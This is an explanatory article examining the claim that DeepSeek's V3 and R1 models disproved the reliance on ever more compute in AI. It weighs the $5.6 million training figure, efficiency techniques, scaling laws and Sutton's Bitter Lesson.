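# The claim that DeepSeek disproved "大力出奇迹" (brute force works miracles)

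## What was claimed about DeepSeek and brute force

大力出奇迹 (brute force works miracles) is a Chinese catchphrase for getting results by sheer effort. In the AI industry it stands for the belief that models improve mainly through more computing power, more data and greater size. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released a language model named V3. It said the final training run, which produced the released model, cost about $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Within weeks Chinese commentators were arguing that DeepSeek had disproved the catchphrase. Some meant that good engineering now mattered more than before, and others that the industry had been wrong to rely on ever more chips to build AI.

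### The phrase before and after AI

The phrase literally means "great force brings forth miracles", and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has long used it as a motto. In October 2020, the company put its education products under the brand name Dali, the first word of the phrase. SCMP's *TikTok owner ByteDance consolidates education products under new Dali brand* reports that the name came from a meme popular on Chinese social media several years earlier. The article doesn't identify the meme, but given ByteDance's motto, it is very probably this phrase. According to Wallstreetcn's *Brute Force Yields Miracles* (2026), which carries reporting by the Chinese outlet LatePost, ByteDance applies the motto when it enters a new field by setting up more than one team, spending heavily and running several projects side by side. This is a way of coping with not knowing which attempt will work, and has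 nothing to do with neural networks.

Li Guojie, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, discussed the phrase in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (2025; thoughts on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek). Li wrote that some people in AI treat the scaling law as an axiom, and that "brute force works miracles" is its popular name.

A scaling law is an empirical curve that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of data and computing work used to train it. The error falls predictably as these inputs grow, but with diminishing returns. On the usual form of the curve, every tenfold increase in computing work cuts the error by the same fraction, so a second cut takes a hundred times the original work and a third takes a thousand times. In January 2020, OpenAI published the paper that made these curves famous.

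Li complained that people had come to treat the scaling law, an observed regularity, as an article of faith. Scientists have tested Newton's laws countless times, he wrote, whereas the scaling law sums up a few years of experience at OpenAI and similar companies. He considered it a conjecture about a trend for scientists and a bet on one technical route for investors. He also thought scaling would become unaffordable. By his figures, OpenAI's step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about ten times the parameters, nearly 24 times the chips and nearly 70 times the total computing work. Airliner speeds and chip clock rates eventually stopped rising, and Li expected large models to reach a limit too.

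Chinese writers often leave "Scaling Law" in English and use it loosely. Laoyaoba's *算力集群Scaling Law(尺度规律)还奏效么?*, a trade-press report on whether the law still works for computing clusters, uses it to mean a plan to install a thousand chips, then ten thousand, then a hundred thousand. So a writer who says the scaling law has failed may mean either the curve relating model performance to scale or a schedule for buying hardware.

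### DeepSeek and its two models

Liang Wenfeng, who runs the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek and for years paid for it out of the fund. The company took no outside investment until 2026 and had far fewer advanced chips than its American rivals. According to DoNews' *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), having little money and hardware shaped how DeepSeek worked, because it had to rely on design to improve performance. Most of its staff were young graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities, and Deutsche Welle (2025) compared the company to a research laboratory.

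DeepSeek was known for low prices before V3. V2, released in May 2024, cost one yuan (about $0.14) per million tokens, where a token is roughly a short word or part of one. Alibaba's cloud division responded by cutting its prices by up to 97%.

A language model consists of many adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. The computation this takes is called training compute, though people also use "compute" for running a finished model (inference) and for the chips themselves. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six FLOP per parameter per token.

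Another measure is the GPU-hour, one AI chip running for one hour. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia adapted for China to satisfy American export rules. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips, so the training would take about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $5.576 million.

Part of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Each expert layer has 256 specialised sub-networks, a few of which are used for each token, and one shared sub-network that always runs. By the rule of thumb, training V3 takes about 220 billion FLOP per token, while a model of the same size that used all its parameters would need about 4 trillion. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai news magazine,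 compared the design to a clinic that sends each question to the right specialist instead of calling the whole staff together. The comparison is slightly too simple, because the model selects experts separately for each token at each expert layer, rather than once per question.

According to Li, DeepSeek also redesigned the attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), which cut memory use to 5–13% of that of other large models. *DeepSeek-R1是怎样炼成的？* (Zhang, 2025) lists several more efficiency measures: arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, training the model to predict several tokens at once, and hand-tuned code close to the level of the chip.

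R1 owes its abilities to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same problem several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Xinmin Weekly wrote that this process needed no human-labelled data, while DeepSeek itself said it used very little. Zhang attributes training without such data to R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, which suggests where the confusion arose.

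R1's American counterpart was OpenAI's o1. Models of this type do better on hard problems by using more compute while they answer. This matters for the argument about chips because a model that is cheap to train can still need a lot of hardware to run.

### A moderate version and a strong one

Li came closest to the claim in his essay, which he finished in early February 2025. He wrote that DeepSeek marks the shift of AI training from an "extensive" stage of brute force to an "intensive" stage of optimising whole systems. The terms come from economics, where extensive growth comes from adding inputs and intensive growth from using them better. Li thought DeepSeek had broken the "superstition" that high compute and high spending were the only way to develop AI. As further evidence he cited s1, a model that a Stanford team made by fine-tuning an Alibaba model on the output of a Google model.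 Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and cost less than $50, and by Li's account s1 outperformed o1-preview, an early release of o1. He conceded that such a model might be less general than those of the big companies.

The same essay contains two qualifications that retellings tend to omit. Li wrote that DeepSeek's success did not negate the important role of compute, and he expected inference to become the main source of demand because far more machines run models than train them. He also wrote that there were no grounds for saying scaling had ended. In his view, the connections in artificial networks were still at least a hundred times less complex than the brain's, and only results would show whether further growth was worth the cost.

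Li leaned toward the view that returns from scaling were weakening. He took the delay of GPT-5, which OpenAI had yet to release, as a possible sign of this. He also cited the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever as saying that scaling had hit a ceiling, and attributed second thoughts to Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" advocates of scaling often quote. Such doubts predated V3. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) dates the diminishing returns to mid-2024, when developers were beginning to turn from costly pre-training to cheaper fine-tuning and longer reasoning. Li's overall position was that the balance between compute and engineering had shifted, but that compute still mattered.

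An article in the overseas edition of the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, reversed the catchphrase, summing up R1 as "小力创造奇迹" (small force creates miracles). The article, which Huanqiu carried online as *锚定AI普惠“新坐标”* (2025), concluded more cautiously that the contest between large models "perhaps" did not depend on scale alone. But it also made the much stronger claim that DeepSeek had broken the "compute dependence" of training.

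Wu Yanjun, deputy director of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (2025) that the scaling law had reached a turning point and that DeepSeek had made up for weak hardware with better software. To illustrate how much software can matter, he cited a paper in *Science* in which multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 25,552 seconds in plain Python, 543 seconds in C, and 0.41 seconds after programmers optimized the code for the processor. The software changes made the calculation more than 60,000 times faster. The example shows how much inefficient code can be improved, but it doesn't measure DeepSeek's advantage, because no AI laboratory trains its models in plain Python.

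The strongest version of the claim appeared in Xinmin Weekly, in an editor's note that uses the catchphrase itself. Chen (2025) described an industry that competed on parameters, chips and data because it believed that brute force works miracles. Chen wrote that DeepSeek had proved real technical innovation could escape this trap. In Chen's view, an "efficiency revolution" could replace the contest of scale, and latecomers could break the hold of those who owned the most compute. Li, by contrast, saw efficiency as a supplement to scale.

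### The strong version step by step

Put in order, the strong version runs as follows.

1. **V3 roughly matches the leading American models.** Jiang (2025), in *算力竞赛加剧？*, another article in Xinmin Weekly, placed V3 close to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 level with o1 in mathematics, programming and reasoning.
2. **V3 cost $5.6 million, and its rivals cost $100 million or more.** The usual comparison was with GPT-4o, at about $100 million. Xinmin Weekly added Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model like V3, which took 30.8 million GPU-hours and more than $60 million. That is below the round figure in the slogan but still eleven times V3's chip time.
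3. **So better algorithms can replace large compute.** If two developers reach the same level and one uses a small fraction of the hardware, the rest of the hardware was not necessary.
4. **So scaling is the wrong path, and demand for chips will fall.** Xinmin Weekly reasoned that once the need for compute drops by an order of magnitude, the chips that technology giants have hoarded may become sunk costs overnight. It also reported forecasts that demand for electricity and large data centres would shrink along with demand for chips.

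The first two steps concern particular models and their costs. The third draws a general rule from them, and the fourth predicts what other companies will do once they know the rule. It is therefore possible to accept the early steps and reject the last. Li did roughly that when he agreed that DeepSeek had caught up with the closed American models at low cost but still expected compute to matter.

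It is hard to find one person who made the complete argument. Chen stopped short of predicting weaker chip sales. Jiang's article in Xinmin Weekly set out the forecast that "violently piling up compute" was about to end, then disputed it by citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises its total consumption.

Step 4 became famous because investors appeared to act on it. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, erasing roughly $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history. Shares of AMD, another chipmaker, fell more than 6%, Microsoft's fell 2%, and those of electricity suppliers fell too. The $5.6 million figure had been public for a month by then. The newer developments were R1, released a week earlier, and the DeepSeek app's rise to the top of Apple's American download chart.

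American commentators drew a similar lesson. Axios' *DeepSeek erodes AI industry's "size is everything" faith*, from the day after the fall, called the industry's "religion of scale" the first big casualty. As an example of this belief, it cited an essay in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI gets "predictably better with scale". Axios did not expect companies to stop buying chips or building data centres, but said they might need fewer than everyone had assumed.

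After the scare had passed, Guancha's *从DeepSeek到K3* (July 2026) still credited DeepSeek with proving that endlessly adding GPUs is not the only way to improve AI. But it describes the result as a new definition of the scaling law, in which scale is the product of algorithms, data and engineering and no longer a simple sum of expensive compute. This keeps the law but changes what counts as scale, which is closer to Li's position than to Chen's.

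## What the $5.6 million counts and what it leaves out

The $5.6 million comes from a table in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, which used 2.664 million GPU-hours. Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

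The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own, so it may never have paid that price. At $1 per GPU-hour the same run would cost $2.8 million, and at $4 it would cost $11.2 million. GPU-hours are therefore better than dollars for comparing training runs.

DeepSeek wrote directly after the total that the $5.6 million excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments" on the model's design, algorithms and data. (An ablation experiment trains a model with and without some component to find out what the component contributes.) The table lists post-training at only $10,000, partly because DeepSeek produced the reasoning examples for it with an internal version of R1 and many of the other examples with an older model, V2.5. The table doesn't include the cost of developing either model.

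The technical report gives enough detail to estimate the compute used in some of the experiments that the $5.6 million leaves out. DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction, a new way of balancing load across the experts, and 8-bit arithmetic on models of about 230 billion parameters, of which about 21 billion were active for any one token. The tests used 540 billion, 578 billion and about a trillion tokens, respectively. If each test took two full runs, one with the new method and one without, the total was about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token. That is about a sixth of the compute used in the final run, and it covers only the large experiments that DeepSeek chose to publish.

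After R1 came out, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated even the cost of the final run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing work behind AI models, checked the figure in January 2025. By the same rule, V3's pre-training needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion FLOP, or about 3 × 10²⁴. An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so 2.664 million GPU-hours could supply about 1.4 × 10²⁵. The run therefore used only about 23% of the chips' theoretical capacity. Epoch found this unremarkable and was more puzzled that the run had cost so much.

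People also doubted the figure because V3 seemed too good for so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and did clearly worse on benchmarks, which Epoch explained by noting that it lacked many of V3's design improvements. The check is limited because, although anyone can count a released model's parameters, outsiders can't verify the number of training tokens, as Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The work DeepSeek declared fits comfortably into the time it declared, and there is no sign of anything hidden, but this doesn't prove that it declared everything.

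### How DeepSeek made the run cheap

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, in which V3 sends each token to only 8 of the 256 specialised experts in a layer. If most tokens go to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's training program instead lowers an expert's chance of selection when it has too many tokens and raises that chance when it has too few. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, this improved the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 40.2 to 46.3, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

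Splitting a model into experts creates a second problem, because the experts sit on different chips and data must travel between them at every expert layer. Epoch estimated that just sending the tokens to their experts would move about 10²⁰ bytes, which would take more than 11 days if it all went over the slower network links. Adding the return trips and the backward pass (the part of training that works out how to adjust the parameters) could push the total past 55 days, the length of the entire run. The H800 added to the problem because Nvidia had slowed its connections to other chips.

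DeepSeek had its chips communicate and calculate at the same time. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds small batches of text through the model from both ends and pairs them so that data for one batch is in transit while the chip works on another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic over the slowest links.

Using 8 bits per number instead of the usual 16 halves the memory each number needs and in theory doubles the speed of multiplication. But eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values. If a large block of numbers shares one scale, a single extreme value stretches the scale and leaves the others with very little precision. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 values passing through the network and for every 128-by-128 block of parameters, and kept the most sensitive components at higher precision. In trials of about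 a trillion tokens, the model's error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that leading American laboratories had already been training in 8 bits for some time.

Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's redesigned attention mechanism, mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run, although it is often cited to explain the $5.6 million. While a model writes, it ordinarily stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token at each attention layer to avoid recomputing them. For long texts this takes a lot of memory. If *h* is the vector that represents a token, V3 instead stores a much shorter vector *c* = *W*₁*h*, and recovers the key as *W*₂*c* and the value as *W*₃*c*, where the *W*s are matrices that the model learns in training. (A small extra vector records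 the token's position.) This saves a lot of memory but requires more arithmetic when the text is long. DeepSeek credits latent attention with efficient inference and the mixture-of-experts design with economical training, so latent attention helps explain DeepSeek's low prices more than the cost of the training run.

### The comparison with Llama

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the best available comparison, because Meta also published its GPU-hours. It took 11 times as much chip time as V3. Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* puts the total at 30.84 million GPU-hours, for training on 15 trillion tokens. The chips were similar, with DeepSeek's H800s calculating as fast as Meta's H100s.

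The mixture of experts seems to account for almost all of the 11-fold saving in chip time. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and the two models were trained on almost the same amount of text. Llama's training therefore took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times V3's figure. Since it also took 11 times as many GPU-hours, both companies got roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP out of each GPU-hour. The 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe were still necessary, because without them the traffic between experts would have cancelled much of the saving.

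Before post-training, V3 scored 61.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems against Llama's 49.0, and 87.1 on MMLU against 84.4. Llama was very slightly better at predicting ordinary text, the task both models were trained on (0.542 bits per byte against 0.548, where lower is better). These are DeepSeek's own measurements, but even if they somewhat favor V3, they support the claim that it matched Meta's largest model with about an eleventh of the chip time. They don't show the same ratio for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which don't publish GPU-hours for their leading models.

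### From one run to a whole company

Much of the argument over DeepSeek's costs came from people comparing different things. The table goes from the narrowest figure to the widest.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.58 million | Reported GPU-hours at $2 |
| The same, plus R1's further training | $5.87 million | Reported GPU-hours at $2 |
| Pre-training experiments for V3 | $11–22 million | Outside estimate of compute, priced at $2 |
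| One year of running the company | About $500 million | Outside estimate |
| Chips bought over the company's history | More than $500 million | Outside estimate |
| Servers, including those shared with High-Flyer | About $1.6 billion | Outside estimate |

DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost of $294,000 only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Headlines that gave $294,000 as the price of a leading AI model left out about 95% of the cost, even by the narrowest measure.

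Some outlets also reported that R1 trained on 648 chips. This is probably a misreading of "64*8", or 512, the cluster size given in DeepSeek's R1 paper. R1-Zero took 198 hours on those chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours, and R1 took 80 hours, or 41,000. Producing training examples took another 5,000. This matches the total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 each, whereas 648 chips would give about 185,000 GPU-hours. A Reuters story carried by CTV News mentions only the 80 hours, which account for $82,000 of the $294,000.

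Epoch had guessed a higher figure for R1, about $1 million, but warned that the guess was as likely to be too high as too low. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek didn't disclose R1's compute because doing so would reveal that it had more chips than its story implied. The published figure does not support that suspicion, although it excludes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

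DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' spending. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, the company acknowledged that V3's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not added these answers on purpose, and told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be certain of this, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the method could work without such copying.

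Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the American institute Ai2, is the usual source on the compute used for the experiments behind V3. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, he estimated that they took two to four times the compute in DeepSeek's table. Laboratories commonly test ideas in thousands of small runs before committing to a large one, and Lambert's own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to find the recipe for one release. His estimate is an informed guess made without data from inside DeepSeek. He also estimated that running the company cost close to $500 million a year, most of it for chips.

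The largest estimates come from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who were confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. They put the capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believed that DeepSeek shared access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs with High-Flyer, and that the two companies used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training.

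The count of 50,000 refers to Hopper chips, which include the H100, the H800 and the H20, a chip much less suited to training. Amodei had spoken in interviews of "50,000 H100s" but later corrected himself. Patel and colleagues counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which would leave some 30,000 H20s. Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek had any H100s. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that it had obtained large volumes of them after the export ban, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

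Liang Wenfeng spoke to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he put DeepSeek's compute at the equivalent of about 20,000 "H" chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but institutions that invested in the company told 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that it was genuine. If Liang counted weaker chips such as the H20 as only a small fraction of an "H" chip, his figure could be compatible with the SemiAnalysis count. If he didn't, that count was probably too high, or many of the chips were High-Flyer's.

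### Two bad comparisons and a better one

Admirers of DeepSeek compare its $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend on AI. The first figure covers one training run, while the second covers entire budgets, including failed runs, research, salaries and the chips that serve customers. The usual figure of $100 million for a rival model is a fairer comparison, but it is also uncertain. It comes from Sam Altman's 2023 remark that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than that. The remark predates GPT-4o, and OpenAI has never published a detailed breakdown.

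Sceptics made the opposite mistake when they said that V3 really cost $1.6 billion. That figure is for servers, which last for years and do many jobs. A fleet of 50,000 chips running day and night supplies 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's final run used the equivalent of 0.6% of that. With 20,000 chips, the share would be 1.6%. The SemiAnalysis estimates are consistent with DeepSeek's assumption of $2 per GPU-hour. If the $1.6 billion for servers and the $944 million for operating them cover four years of constant use, a GPU-hour costs about $1.45. If the chips are busy only half the time, it costs about $2.90.

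A fair comparison is between single training runs. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20–50 million, Anthropic spent roughly four to nine times as much as DeepSeek. That is a large gap, but far smaller than the one between a few million dollars and several billion. Amodei gave no GPU-hours, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure or confirm that it covers the same items as DeepSeek's.

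The evidence is weaker for whole companies. Lambert compared his figure of $500 million a year for DeepSeek with spending that approached or exceeded $10 billion at American technology companies, about twenty times as much. Amodei thought DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI laboratories, since by his guess they had only two to three times as many chips. But he relied on the count of 50,000 chips, which overstates DeepSeek's resources if H20s are treated as equal to the others. On either account, DeepSeek had fewer resources than its rivals, but it did not build leading models on a total budget of a few million dollars. It has since become much larger. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026, close to 2,900 times the price of V3's final run. The money was reportedly for training,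 computing infrastructure and recruitment, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

### How close V3 came to the American models

A low cost matters for the argument only if V3 was about as good as the models it was compared with. DeepSeek tested it against the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores below are percentages.

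| Test | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

V3 was well ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics, where the examples from R1 probably helped. It was behind Claude in science and practical programming, and behind both models in recalling facts in English. Users who compared answers on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, placed it in the top ten. Lambert, who used it daily for a week, found it very capable but less polished than Claude or ChatGPT. So the first step of the argument is roughly right for GPT-4o, but less so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

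R1 was similarly close to o1. Epoch found 11 benchmarks with scores for both, and o1 scored higher on 6 of them. Epoch still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because companies tend to publish results that make their own models look good.

GPT-4o was already seven months old when V3 appeared, and developers had since learned to train equally good models for less. Amodei judged that V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, at "a good deal less cost". He had an interest in this conclusion, both as a competitor and because his essay argued for stricter export controls on chips. But Epoch, which is outside the industry, similarly estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency.

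DeepSeek had not caught up with the United States by 2026. In the leaked talk, Liang said the company was 12 to 18 months behind and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the compute. Phoenix Finance's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that he hoped to reduce the lag to six months, or even three.

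## Whether cheaper training contradicts scaling and the Bitter Lesson

People who said DeepSeek had disproved brute force were usually arguing against several ideas at once. The scaling law is an empirical curve, while spending ever more on compute is a business strategy, which could fail even if the curve is accurate. The Bitter Lesson, which Richard Sutton set out in 2019, is a thesis about which kinds of method work best in the long run. V3's low cost could be evidence against one of these ideas but not the others.

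### How efficiency moves the curve

In a simple form, the scaling law is

error = *E* + *a* / *C*ᵇ

where *C* is training compute, *E* is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* depend on how the developer builds and trains the model. In experiments on small models, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured *b* at 0.093. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the error above the floor.

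A compute multiplier is an improvement that gives the same result as using *N* times as much compute. In the formula, it replaces *C* with *N* × *C* and leaves *b* unchanged. The error is lower at every budget, but the next tenfold increase in compute still removes 19% of the remaining error.

In Amodei's simplified example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A 2x multiplier cuts the cost of reaching 40% to $5 million and of reaching 60% to $50 million, so reaching 60% still costs ten times as much. A developer who still spends $10 million reaches about 46%.

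This exposes a gap in step 3 of the argument. If one developer matches another with a tenth of the hardware, a developer who already knew the better methods wouldn't have needed the other nine-tenths to reach that level of performance. Using those methods on all the hardware would have produced a better model.

Li objected to scaling on different grounds, writing that steady gains in performance require exponential growth in model size, data and compute, with inputs doubling every few months. This is correct, but it also follows from the formula and from Amodei's example, in which each 20-point gain costs ten times as much as the last. By Li's own figure, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took nearly 70 times the compute. That increase would remove about a third of the error above the floor if *b* is 0.093, or about half if *b* is 0.154, the value that Gundlach and colleagues cite from a 2022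 study by DeepMind. Li may turn out to be right that at some point such gains won't be worth the money. That would be a reason to stop spending more on scale, but it wouldn't contradict the curve, which already implies the rising cost.

To refute the law itself, someone would have to train a series of models by one recipe, with enough data for each, and find that the error stopped falling well above the floor predicted from the smaller models. This could happen. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the trends in OpenAI's 2020 paper spanned six orders of magnitude, and nothing guarantees that they continue forever. But V3 is a single model, made by a different recipe from the models people compared it with, so it gives only one point on a new curve, which isn't enough to determine the curve's slope.

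### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Amodei argued that V3 also didn't change the economics of AI, because its efficiency fit an existing trend. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds efficiency gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x. He estimated that together these were cutting the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year. V3 came out 9–12 months after Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so by then an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much. Amodei thought V3 was somewhat worse, by an amount equivalent to halving the compute. Halving the quarter to account for this gives an eighth, so a V3 that cost an eighth as much as the American models would have been on trend.

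This fits well with the previous section's estimate that Anthropic spent four to nine times as much on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as DeepSeek did on V3. But both of Amodei's inputs are guesses. A 2020 paper by his team estimated algorithmic progress at only 1.68x a year, although that figure excludes gains from better hardware and more efficient use of it. If the rate is 1.68x instead of 4x, the expected saving is a little over threefold, so V3 is ahead of the trend.

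There is a more careful estimate of the rate in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then modelled capability as

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *b* is the quality of the algorithms (not the exponent in the scaling law). They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

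At that rate V3's cost was unremarkable. But *k* differed widely between the Llama families, and the resulting range, from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, is too wide to show whether V3 was on trend. V3 also looks more impressive next to Llama 3.1, which Meta released only five months earlier and trained with 11 times the compute. A sixfold annual rate accounts for a factor of about two over five months. Most of the rest probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which was already years old.

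### What Sutton wrote

Li attributed a quotation to "The Bitter Lesson" that does not appear in the essay. In the quotation, researchers repeatedly try to improve performance through ingenious engineering, and lose every time to the crude solution of adding compute. Only its last clause, about general methods winning, resembles what Sutton wrote.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) contrasts methods that use growing computation with methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. Chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning through self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained facts about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge always helps at first,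 then progress levels off, and a method that scales up search or learning eventually overtakes it. The essay uses the phrase "brute force" only when reporting the complaint of the defeated chess researchers.

DeepSeek-V3 is a clear counterexample if the claim is that computation beats clever engineering, as Li worded it, but not if the claim is Sutton's, that computation beats human knowledge of the subject. V3's 8-bit arithmetic and its schedule for moving data between chips contain no facts about mathematics or grammar. They get more useful computation out of the same hardware. Sutton gave the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for the lesson, so cheaper training helps the methods he favored.

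In V3's mixture of experts, the training process determines which tokens go to which experts. Engineers did not build in a human classification of knowledge by, for example, assigning one expert to law and another to chemistry. Li described the mixture of experts as gathering specialised intelligence into general intelligence, but that description fits V4, released in 2026, better. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for different domains and then merged their abilities into one model. People chose the domains, but each specialist still acquired its skill through learning.

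Li said, without citing a source, that Sutton had come to see the scaling law as effective but no cure-all, because AI also needs to keep learning and adapt to its environment. That view would hardly be a reversal. In his 2019 essay, Sutton recommends search and learning, and he ends by asking for agents "that can discover like we can". Someone could agree with the essay and still doubt that adding chips to today's language models is enough.

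Other readers thought DeepSeek confirmed the Bitter Lesson. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued this in January 2025, citing R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training V3's base model on problems in mathematics, programming and similar subjects with reinforcement learning alone, without showing it worked solutions. According to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains of reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek had given the model a way to discover good reasoning for itself, which is very close to Sutton's advice.

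ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, made a similar judgment, calling R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1". A comment quotes this under *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post of Amodei's essay. Amodei himself thought V3 was the real innovation and that R1 essentially replicated o1.

R1-Zero is good but imperfect evidence for the Bitter Lesson. Its base model had already been trained on trillions of tokens of human writing, including many solved problems, and DeepSeek went back to using some worked examples for R1 because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. R1-Zero's low cost also reflects how new this kind of training was. Amodei pointed out that in early 2025 it was at the bottom of its own scaling curve, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies could afford that, and all of them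 were preparing to spend far more.

### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek's public statements suggest that it did not think algorithms could replace large compute. In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet Waves that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that it planned to close the gap by scaling up pre-training.

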